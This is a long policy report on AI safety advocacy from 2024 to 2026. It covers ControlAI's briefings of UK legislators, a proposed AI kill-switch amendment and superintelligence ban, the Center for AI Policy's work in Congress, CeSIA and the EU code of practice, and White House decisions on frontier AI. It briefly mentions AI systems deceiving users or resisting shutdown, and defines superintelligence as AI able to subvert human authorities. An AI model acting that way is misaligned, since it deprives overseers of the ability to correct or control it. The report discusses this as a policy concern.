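Neither ControlAI nor the Center for AI Policy had a government post or an advisory role, so both needed legislators to act for them. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, persuaded 125 politicians between late 2024 and May 2026 to sign a statement about the danger of human extinction from AI. Its staff met a minister about once in that period. In Washington, the Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress in a similar way until it ran out of money in 2025. Researchers at the AI Security Institute, by contrast, can reach the prime minister but have had little to do with MPs.

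### How ControlAI recruits a politician

ControlAI started in the autumn of 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, who delivered the briefings, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that staff contacted as many politicians as they could and asked for meetings. By February 2026 they had held 140 first briefings, all but 14 of them with the politicians themselves. MPs made up 42% of the sample and members of the House of Lords 35%. The rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

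Two ControlAI staff usually attend each briefing. They explain, for example, that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so, and that experts do not know how to prevent it. García Martínez found that a politician's party mattered less than whether they knew some computer science or had worked on a problem like climate change. One legislator stopped a briefing halfway through to ask what a single politician could do, and García Martínez now raises practical steps earlier.

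The usual first step is to sign ControlAI's statement. It cites warnings of extinction from scientists and AI company heads, says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. When ControlAI tested the wording, MPs and their staff predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept it.

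The first ten supporters were the hardest to get. After that, support grew steadily with each round of briefings until it reached 40 or 50. At that point, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. ControlAI then encouraged supporters to write articles, put questions to ministers and speak in debates. Finally, it helped them propose amendments and a bill.

Most MPs have between two and five staff, so a finished draft helps them with their work, which Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy. But Hall and Deardorff expected lobbyists to spend their time on existing allies. ControlAI had none, so it first had to win over MPs, most of whom had no opinion on superintelligence.

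### A friendly evaluation

In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author posted an evaluation of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. They credited about three full-time staff with gathering 125 signatures from more than 160 meetings in sixteen months. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the UK Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords.

About 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the cause signed after a meeting. That rate covers only those who agreed to meet, who were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation. It also leaves out everyone who signed by email or before a meeting began. At that rate, the meetings would have produced about 80 signatures even if all of them had been first meetings with unpersuaded politicians, so at least 40 people must have signed some other way.

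Emails from the public achieved much less. About 50,000 people in Britain are on ControlAI's mailing list, and they have sent over 10,000 emails, which led to five to ten signatures according to the evaluation. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, although García Martínez thinks the emails also made MPs take the problem more seriously.

The evaluation compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns, chosen to vary in method, size and cause. Two of them, a Palestine solidarity pledge for local councillors and Greenpeace's drive for pledges from voters, did not recruit parliamentarians. The table shows the other six.

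| Campaign | Parliamentary supporters | Time | Staff on parliamentary work | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | Signed a statement on extinction risk and regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 | About 5.5 years | 1–2 | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | About 12 months | 3–5 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | Signed a motion for a climate law |
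| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | Accepted broad environmental principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informally | Signed open letters |
| Results UK | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | Joined all-party groups |

The comparison found that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. Counting all supporters, ControlAI gained about eight a month, against seven for the People's Pledge and fewer than four for Zero Hour. But only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs. Counting MPs alone, it recruited about three a month, the same as Zero Hour and fewer than half as many as the People's Pledge. The Big Ask gained almost ten MPs a month, but it asked them to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little.

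ControlAI had the hardest subject. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and 61% of the public already wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. Three people recruited 46 MPs to an unfamiliar cause, which is a good result, but the figures do not show that their method is faster than older ones.

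The authors also disclosed a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff. ControlAI supplied much of the data about itself and commented on a draft. The authors chose the comparison campaigns and recommended that donors give ControlAI more money. The totals are probably right, because signing is public, but an independent evaluator might have put more weight on the number of MPs.

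### Why signatures are not policy

Signing does not oblige an MP to vote for anything. ControlAI's signatories made up about 7% of the House of Commons and came from several parties, while a government with a majority controls most of the Commons' time and usually wins its votes. Backbenchers can force a government to act, as Charbel noted, but normally only when enough of those on its own side threaten to rebel.

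The statement was also fairly easy for a Labour MP to accept, despite the word "extinction". The only policy it proposed was binding regulation, which Labour's 2024 manifesto had already promised. A politician could sign it without supporting the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wanted.

The Big Ask, a climate campaign, shows how much support it can take to turn signatures into law. It won the support of 64% of MPs, got around 200,000 people to write to MPs, and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008. Support can also fall sharply at an election. The Conservative Environment Network went from over 130 MPs to 49 in 2024, when the Conservatives lost heavily.

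ControlAI had very little access to the ministers who could have adopted its proposals. The evaluation found at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, in the official records of ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The technology department's ministers held 314 of the industry meetings, about five a week, and had none with ControlAI. They had 37 meetings with Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and 28 with everyone outside the industry combined.

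These figures make the imbalance look greater than it was, because ControlAI was mostly trying to meet backbenchers, and MPs do not have to publish such meetings. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to see technology companies, such as discussing a new data centre, so these meetings were not necessarily attempts to weaken safety rules. On the other hand, the records leave out informal contact and meetings with ministers' political advisers, both of which probably favour the companies too. ControlAI's own briefing for the prime minister's office may be missing for the same reason.

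The count therefore shows who ministers were hearing from, but not what persuaded them. It also helps explain why some advocates prefer to lobby ministers and their staff directly.

### From speeches to a shutdown power

Supporters first raised the subject in the House of Lords. In a debate on 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes the parliamentary record. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked ministers about an international moratorium, and began by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament). Baroness Foster also thanked it, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). These acknowledgements are good evidence that ControlAI helped with the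 speeches, since neither peer had to mention it.

On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment on "last-resort powers" to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Sobel drafted the amendment with help from ControlAI. The bill's progress through Parliament was public, so ControlAI did not need inside knowledge of the timing.

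The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Under UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important computer networks. The emergency also had to threaten serious consequences, such as large-scale harm to human life. The minister would have had to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* pointed out that, if passed, the amendment could create the first legal definition of superintelligence anywhere.

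The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. On 16 June, MPs rejected another proposed clause, on a digital sovereignty strategy, by 255 votes to 77 and finished their work on the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill went to the Lords without a shutdown power.

In early September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again there with his own amendment, which he called "a necessary emergency kill switch". The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

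That objection is fair for a model running on American servers, which a British minister could not switch off, but weaker against the power Sobel had proposed, which covered data centres in Britain. Officials did say they were considering whether the most serious risks needed further "targeted interventions".

### The superintelligence bill

Sobel had introduced a more ambitious measure, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, three days earlier. ControlAI drafted it, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain, with fines or prison for offenders. The government would have to monitor and restrict work that could lead to such systems, and seek a worldwide ban.

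The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. A regulator would have to judge whether a system had that ability before it was finished, which is presumably why the bill also covers earlier stages of development.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. Bills from individual members seldom pass, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support a ban but were open to narrower measures.

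On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The group was smaller than the 93 at Westminster who had signed ControlAI's statement by May, but its members asked for much more. They also urged Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

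The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. The Commons sat that day with 22 private members' bills listed, but not Sobel's (UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026)). Neither Parliament nor ControlAI appears to have explained why or announced a new date. Being listed would probably have made little difference, since MPs rarely get through more than a few of these bills in a day.

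Meanwhile, in October, the government added a clause to the cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October, apparently the same clause, as a way to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry.

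This came closer to binding regulation than anything else the government had offered, and it used the bill that ControlAI's supporters had been trying to amend since March. But there is no public evidence that they prompted it. Anthropic had twice declined to give the AI Security Institute a new model that September, which gave ministers a strong reason of their own to want testing powers. If the campaign contributed, it more likely did so by showing ministers that Parliament would accept such a clause.

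### Did the campaign prepare Burnham's warning?

Burnham gave his warning to MPs on 30 November, eleven weeks after his government rejected both the kill switch and the ban. For months, ControlAI's supporters had been asking for something like the G20 agreement he now proposed. Soon after Burnham took office, Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that AI safety must be part of the G20 presidency, and the September letter repeated the request.

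The resemblance is only partial. The letter's signatories wanted a "coalition of the willing" and a prohibition, while Burnham's four principles do not ban anything. A British government concerned about AI would also have thought of the G20 on its own, since Britain was about to chair the group.

10 Downing Street credited the institute and the heads of AI companies with informing Burnham's view, and did not mention the parliamentary campaign. Governments have a reason to credit their own experts rather than people whose bill they have just refused to support, so the omission is weak evidence against the campaign's influence. But The Straits Times reported that Burnham also called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since July. A campaign that had been running since 2024 cannot by itself explain that sudden change.

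ControlAI probably made the warning less risky for the prime minister. He might have expected ridicule for talking about losing control of AI, but by November dozens of MPs and peers, including former ministers, had already said more alarming things in public. That may have affected how strongly he spoke, but it is less likely to have determined whether he acted.

Government papers could help show whether the letter influenced the G20 agenda. If AI already had a leading place in drafts from before September, the letter did not put it there. If AI appeared only afterwards, and officials cited the letter or the number of MPs behind it in their advice to Burnham, the case for influence would be much stronger. Testimony from Narayan, the AI minister, would also help, because he would gain nothing by crediting campaigners.

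### The Center for AI Policy in Washington

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) focused on the staff who advise members of Congress and draft their bills, holding more than 400 meetings with them in two years. It was as frank as ControlAI about the possibility of catastrophe, but it also brought detailed legislation. Its main proposal was a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. CAIP also drafted smaller measures on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and companies' safety planning, because it knew Congress was unlikely to pass the main proposal.

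Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. This is more direct evidence of influence than a signature, because the offices changed text they had already written. But the changes would have legal effect only if the bills passed, and Congress was passing very little AI legislation outside the annual defence act. A former CAIP staff member has conceded that nobody really knows how much the organisation achieved.

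CAIP closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, put much of the blame on donors' preference for research. In essays published under the name Mass_Driver and quoted by García Martínez, he estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He thought advocacy should be the field's main activity because the central problem was AI companies' bad incentives, which another paper would not change.

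Green-Lowe supported this with what he had seen in Congress. In December 2024, staff in at least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, an official in a member's district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre was. By his count, four technology companies employed a total of 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, and Amazon employed 126 of them.

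His examples make a good case that Congress needed more people to explain AI. The ratio is less persuasive, because it does not show how many advocates the existing research could usefully support. García Martínez agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money but would put little emphasis on the ratio.

Donors were also cautious because clumsy lobbying can turn a subject into a party dispute or help pass a bad law, whereas a poor research project usually just wastes money. American tax rules discourage gifts to organisations that mainly lobby, since donors cannot deduct them. According to the former staff member, CAIP also hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two of its founding team early on after disagreements about its direction. People familiar with the funding decisions told the staff member that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

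The closure was a serious loss because much of CAIP's work was building relationships with congressional staff, and a successor cannot simply take those over. ControlAI has begun building its own. With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in about nine months. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, but Out-Law thought the bill was unlikely to get far in a Republican Congress. Even with the new Democratic majorities, it would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

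## CeSIA and the EU code of practice: private advice and expert drafting in Europe

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) concentrates on a few officials, while ControlAI briefs as many British legislators as it can. CeSIA's co-founder Charbel-Raphaël Segerie estimates in *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) that 70% of its work is private memos and letters, each meant for one policymaker. The European Commission had outside experts write a code of practice for AI companies and published their drafts, so it is much easier to see what they achieved.

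### Three ways to run a meeting

Charbel started out with an approach he calls the "bazooka", which means delivering prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs, on the assumption that there will be no second meeting. He thinks this can work in a parliament, which has hundreds of members to approach, but is riskier in a ministry, where the three or four people who matter all know each other.

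The slower way to become an adviser is to start as a "useful assistant", who might send an official a short note or introduce them to someone who can help. In the note, the assistant often points out that another official document already contains a certain phrase, so the official can repeat it without political risk. An assistant who becomes a trusted adviser can speak more frankly about catastrophic risk.

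This is one practitioner's judgement. Charbel doesn't say how many officials he has persuaded this way or how many stopped answering, so there is no figure to compare with ControlAI's count of signatures.

Charbel prefers officials in France because the main AI law there, the EU's AI Act, has already passed, and the executive will make most of the remaining choices. The president's office decides what an international AI summit in France will look like. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute works on, whether France supports changes to the Act, and what France puts on the agenda when it chairs the G7 group of large democracies. A small organisation can get to know the few people involved much faster than it can persuade a parliament.

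If Charbel had three times the staff, he would gladly have a third of them work with legislators, as ControlAI does, because friendly members of parliament are useful for open letters, committee questions and political cover.

### The questions in the Hiroshima framework

Some of CeSIA's private work has ended up in public documents, such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations manage the risks of AI. The G7 countries set it up, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers. The OECD launched a second version in Paris on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). Charbel says CeSIA made sure that questions were added on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable.

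Under the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, organisations must explain how they define thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". The earlier version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, mentioned unreasonable risks only as an example of a risk type organisations might define.

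No question in the new version mentions whistleblowers. The closest one, on staff training, gives confidential channels for reporting concerns as an example. Charbel may have been describing a draft, or may think the example is enough.

Charbel's account is the only evidence for CeSIA's part in the threshold question. The OECD credits a pilot involving organisations from seven countries and input from individual experts, whom its announcement does not name. Others also sought changes, and *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) had recommended improvements in January after finding that the first 24 reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and were hard to compare.

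The new question's wording draws on commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which a footnote to the question cites. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If CeSIA did get the question added, it turned a one-off promise into something companies have to explain every year.

They do not have to explain it well, and an organisation without formal thresholds may describe its policies instead. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check that every question has an answer but not whether the answers are true, though the OECD may delist an organisation whose answers prove false. The OECD's list shows that it published 31 reports on 2 October 2026, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. A company may find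 it awkward to admit publicly that it has no threshold, but the framework does not require it to respect one.

### The call for red lines

CeSIA also campaigns in public. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders met in New York for the UN General Assembly, it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with The Future Society, another non-profit, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people had signed by then, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The number has since passed 300.

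The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that are binding on everyone. Some would cover uses of AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch, and others would cover what AI systems are able to do. The call gives examples but endorses no particular list, which made it easier to sign but left governments with the hardest part, deciding what to prohibit.

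Three days after the launch, Annalena Baerbock, the General Assembly's president, opened a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). Member states had already agreed to create the dialogue that August, so the call did not cause it. But calls for red lines were common when the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Charbel counts more than 200 among 1,534 submissions in a companion essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026).

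The phrase "red lines" had spread further than the worry behind it. Only 15 of the submissions mentioned superintelligence and one mentioned "takeover", although about 7% raised loss of control in some form. Some groups used the phrase differently. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), for example, called for prohibitions on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. Governments do not appear to have agreed on any list of red lines by early December, and the compact that Andy Burnham wants would come almost a year after the deadline.

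Charbel reports a more direct result at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. A working group there was drafting a report on red lines that covered uses of AI but not the behaviour of AI systems, and had almost nothing on loss of control. CeSIA objected and wrote the missing section, and the group added it. If the drafts confirm this, it would be better evidence of influence than the Hiroshima question, because the group had largely left the subject out before CeSIA objected. But UNESCO does not appear to have published the report yet, so the section could still change.

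### Four objections to working in private

Someone who works on AI policy in France objected to Charbel that outsiders can't see a bad private memo, so nobody criticises it and its author may never learn. If only a few officials matter, one clumsy adviser could put them off every other AI safety organisation, and those organisations wouldn't know why. Charbel replied that much of his essay is about avoiding this, and that CeSIA takes advice from people with political experience.

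That is a weaker check than publication. For instance, anyone can find the gap in the whistleblower claim because the OECD published both questionnaires. CeSIA could get some of the same benefit by releasing its memos a year or two after a decision, though officials might then be less willing to receive them.

Advisers may also start telling officials what they want to hear, since anyone whose access depends on an official's goodwill has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. Charbel agrees that an adviser who never explains the risks becomes a sycophant. His own record is mixed. CeSIA took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. But it took a different approach when around ten organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The draft named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the organisations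 feared that officials would stop reading. After arguing for more candour for two weeks, CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission. It gave up the safety of a coalition to do so, but only the recipients of its private memos know whether those are as frank.

Charbel calls the fragility of access one of the strongest objections and does not claim to have an answer. An adviser's contacts can all lose their jobs after an election, whereas support among legislators and the public takes longer to build but lasts longer. Recent French politics makes the problem worse than he suggests. The National Assembly brought down two prime ministers between December 2024 and September 2025, and a French minister's personal staff normally leave with the minister. President Macron cannot stand again in 2027, so the president's office will change hands too. Advisers therefore have a good reason to focus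 on the wording of documents, which can outlast the people who accepted it.

Gabriel Alfour objects that officials cite language they already found acceptable. His objection fits the Hiroshima question well, since both halves of its wording came from earlier official texts. Charbel uses such precedents deliberately. He argues that campaigners who hold out for a moratorium neglect modest measures, like transparency and incident reporting, that have a serious chance of passing.

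Whether Charbel is right depends partly on how safety measures fail. Suppose three measures each miss a dangerous model 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it in only 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if a model capable enough to get past one can get past all of them, the extra measures don't reduce the 20%. Charbel thinks audits, release thresholds and liability rules fail for different enough reasons that adding them helps, but he is less sure about technical safeguards. People who expect the failures to coincide have good reason to prefer ControlAI's approach, even if it is much less likely to succeed.

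### How experts drafted the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice, which the Commission's AI Office had to organise. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't sign it must show their compliance in some other way.

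Charbel writes that the AI Office first planned to draft the code with industry but without civil society, and he credits people working behind the scenes with changing that plan. He doesn't name them or claim credit for CeSIA. Several members of the European Parliament had publicly objected to the plan in the summer of 2024, so public pressure explains the change at least as well as private work does.

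About 1,000 participants joined, including AI companies, rights holders, safety researchers and campaigners. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to chair four working groups and write the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures against severe risks. Markus Anderljung of Britain's Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance.

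The chairs wrote a draft, collected written comments, held meetings with participants and separate workshops with model developers, and then revised the draft. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Every participant could read the current text and knew when comments closed. RAND's researchers had needed private contacts to get the same kind of information about President Biden's executive order.

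### Independent evaluation, from first draft to last

The duty to let outsiders test a model shows how the text developed:

- In the first draft, companies would ensure enough independent expert testing before release, with little detail about who would do it or when they could skip it.
- In the March 2025 draft, they would obtain an external assessment before release unless they could show that the model was safe enough to go without one.
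- Under the final code, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for each severe risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A company is exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

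The exemptions are generous. A developer initially decides for itself whether its new model is "similarly safe" to an old one, and few organisations can test frontier models, so some developers will search in good faith and find no evaluator. But the duty to seek external evaluation stayed in the code, whereas California's legislators left independent audits out of SB 53.

It also went further than the Act, whose preamble allows developers to meet their testing obligations through internal or external testing. The Commission had to produce some kind of code whoever chaired the groups, and the Act already mentioned models that copy themselves or escape control. But the Act did not make outside evaluation compulsory, so the experts who drafted the code very probably made a difference on that point, although the drafts do not show whose comments persuaded them.

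### Complaints from both sides

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code did go further than the Act in asking for outside evaluation, which the Act had left optional. Google signed, but complained that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Also in July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to delay the Act's main obligations by two years.

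Campaigners thought industry had too much influence over the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, objected to the developers' separate workshops with the chairs. According to Charbel's companion essay, the same group counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

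Rights groups also objected that the March draft moved discrimination and several other harms to a list that companies could choose to consider. The final code required developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying dangers, but required a full assessment in every case for only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are mostly the risks that AI safety researchers worry about. The Act's definition of systemic risk, which focuses on what the most capable models can do on a large scale, contributed to this selection, and the researchers' presence among the chairs may have too.

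### Who signed, and who enforces it

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the main Chinese developers did not sign.

Signing the code has been a poor guide to a company's safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on a wider range of practices than the code covers, ranked Mistral last and xAI seventh, both with failing grades. It ranked Meta, which had refused to sign, fourth. The index came out in July, a few weeks before the Commission could start penalising companies.

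The Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

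CeSIA is also helping the AI Office develop tests for harmful manipulation, which gives it a technical role in applying the code. But Charbel doubts that the Commission will use its powers, and thinks it entirely plausible that the Act will lead to no meaningful penalties even where companies plainly break it. He points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which the largest platforms had to comply with from August 2023. The Commission imposed its first fine under it, €120 million on X, in December 2025. At the same pace, the first fine on an AI developer would come in late 2028.

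Some important decisions also fall outside the Act. Charbel notes that the Act did not cover Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not put the model on the European market. European officials who wanted to know what Mythos could do had to ask Anthropic or the American government, and had no right to an answer.

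## White House decisions on frontier AI in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that European officials had no right to examine, also alarmed senior officials in Washington. In the spring of 2026 they drafted an executive order that would have let the government test the most capable models before release. President Trump cancelled the signing in May and signed a milder order in June. He held back from creating an industry-funded regulator that summer, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with six companies.

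The June order, the accord and Trump's remarks are public. Accounts of who persuaded him come mostly from unnamed officials and executives, some of whom had just lost an argument and had reason to blame a rival.

### Concern over Mythos

Mythos set off days of round-the-clock calls, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction carried by Hindustan Times. An unnamed senior official called it a "red flashing light" inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banking system.

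Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had not usually dealt with AI policy, but she was receptive to Bessent's concerns. Relations with Anthropic were poor after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Wiles helped to reopen contact, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). On 17 April an official said she would meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to discuss Mythos (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

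The Journal's sources said a White House team had spent months negotiating more oversight of AI and had consulted a range of executives. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which summarised a Washington Post report, said work on the order had taken weeks. The shorter figure fits the dates better, since the signing was planned for only about six weeks after Mythos was announced.

Under the draft, the National Security Agency (NSA) would lead secret tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could choose to give the government access up to 90 days early, so that officials could find weaknesses and have them patched. The draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.

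Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had proposed something similar in the online journal Lawfare. They called for a period in which officials could "kick the tires" of a new model. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, noted the similarity but did not claim that officials had used the proposal. The Commerce Department's existing agreements to test companies' models before release were another obvious precedent.

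Some of Trump's supporters thought the government should go further. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others urged him to make testing mandatory.

### David Sacks's call

White House staff began giving companies details of the order on the night of Tuesday 19 May, according to four unnamed people cited in *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). On Wednesday the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the following afternoon. Companies that disliked the order had less than two days to stop it. News reports also carried details that week, but few readers had direct access to the president.

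David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March, when he left to co-chair a presidential council on science and technology. Officials believed he supported Trump's AI order, but on Wednesday night he began raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* On Thursday morning he rang Trump "unbeknownst to anybody", as one unnamed official put it. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to begin, while some executives were already flying in.

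Sacks argued that companies would feel obliged to get clearance whatever the order said, that reviews could delay even small updates, and that a later administration could use the system more harshly. Officials replied that minor updates would not need review and that the order would not bind a later administration. Sacks had a point about the pressure to take part, since a company that skipped the review and then had an accident would look reckless. His worry about a later administration was weaker because it could write a stricter order from scratch, although an existing testing system would make that easier.

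It is less certain who else changed Trump's mind. The Washington Post, citing three unnamed people, reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also called Trump before the cancellation. Musk denied it and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the objectors had sympathisers at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

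Trump confirmed the reason for shelving the order, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, but he did not confirm who had called him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who said the order was "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive word for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, later attributed the quotation to Sacks.

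Despite these gaps, the evidence that Sacks influenced the decision is strong. Trump had apparently decided to sign, since the White House had sent out the invitations, and sources for several news organisations independently described the same call. Trump's dislike of regulation made him easy to persuade, but it had not stopped him from planning to sign.

Political donations do not explain the outcome well. According to Semafor's source, OpenAI supported the order. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Trump and affiliated organisations. The Journal reported that some officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, because his firm owned stakes in many AI startups. It did not report that they found anything improper.

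### The order Trump signed in June

Wiles and Bessent urged Trump to reconsider, according to the Journal's sources, and on 2 June he signed a new version. Newsday reported that there was no ceremony this time. The new version was nearly identical to the May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences: the maximum period of early access fell from 90 days to 30, and the commerce secretary joined the list of officials to consult.

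Sacks's call therefore delayed the order by 12 days and probably helped to shorten the review. Some companies had already been pushing for a 14-day review, so officials might have shortened it anyway.

A shorter review gives testers less time with each model but fewer models to examine at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, had pointed out that companies once released six models in three months. At that rate, testers would have about six models at once if they kept each for 90 days, and about two with a 30-day limit. A small office might do better work on two models than on six, if a month is long enough to find the serious problems.

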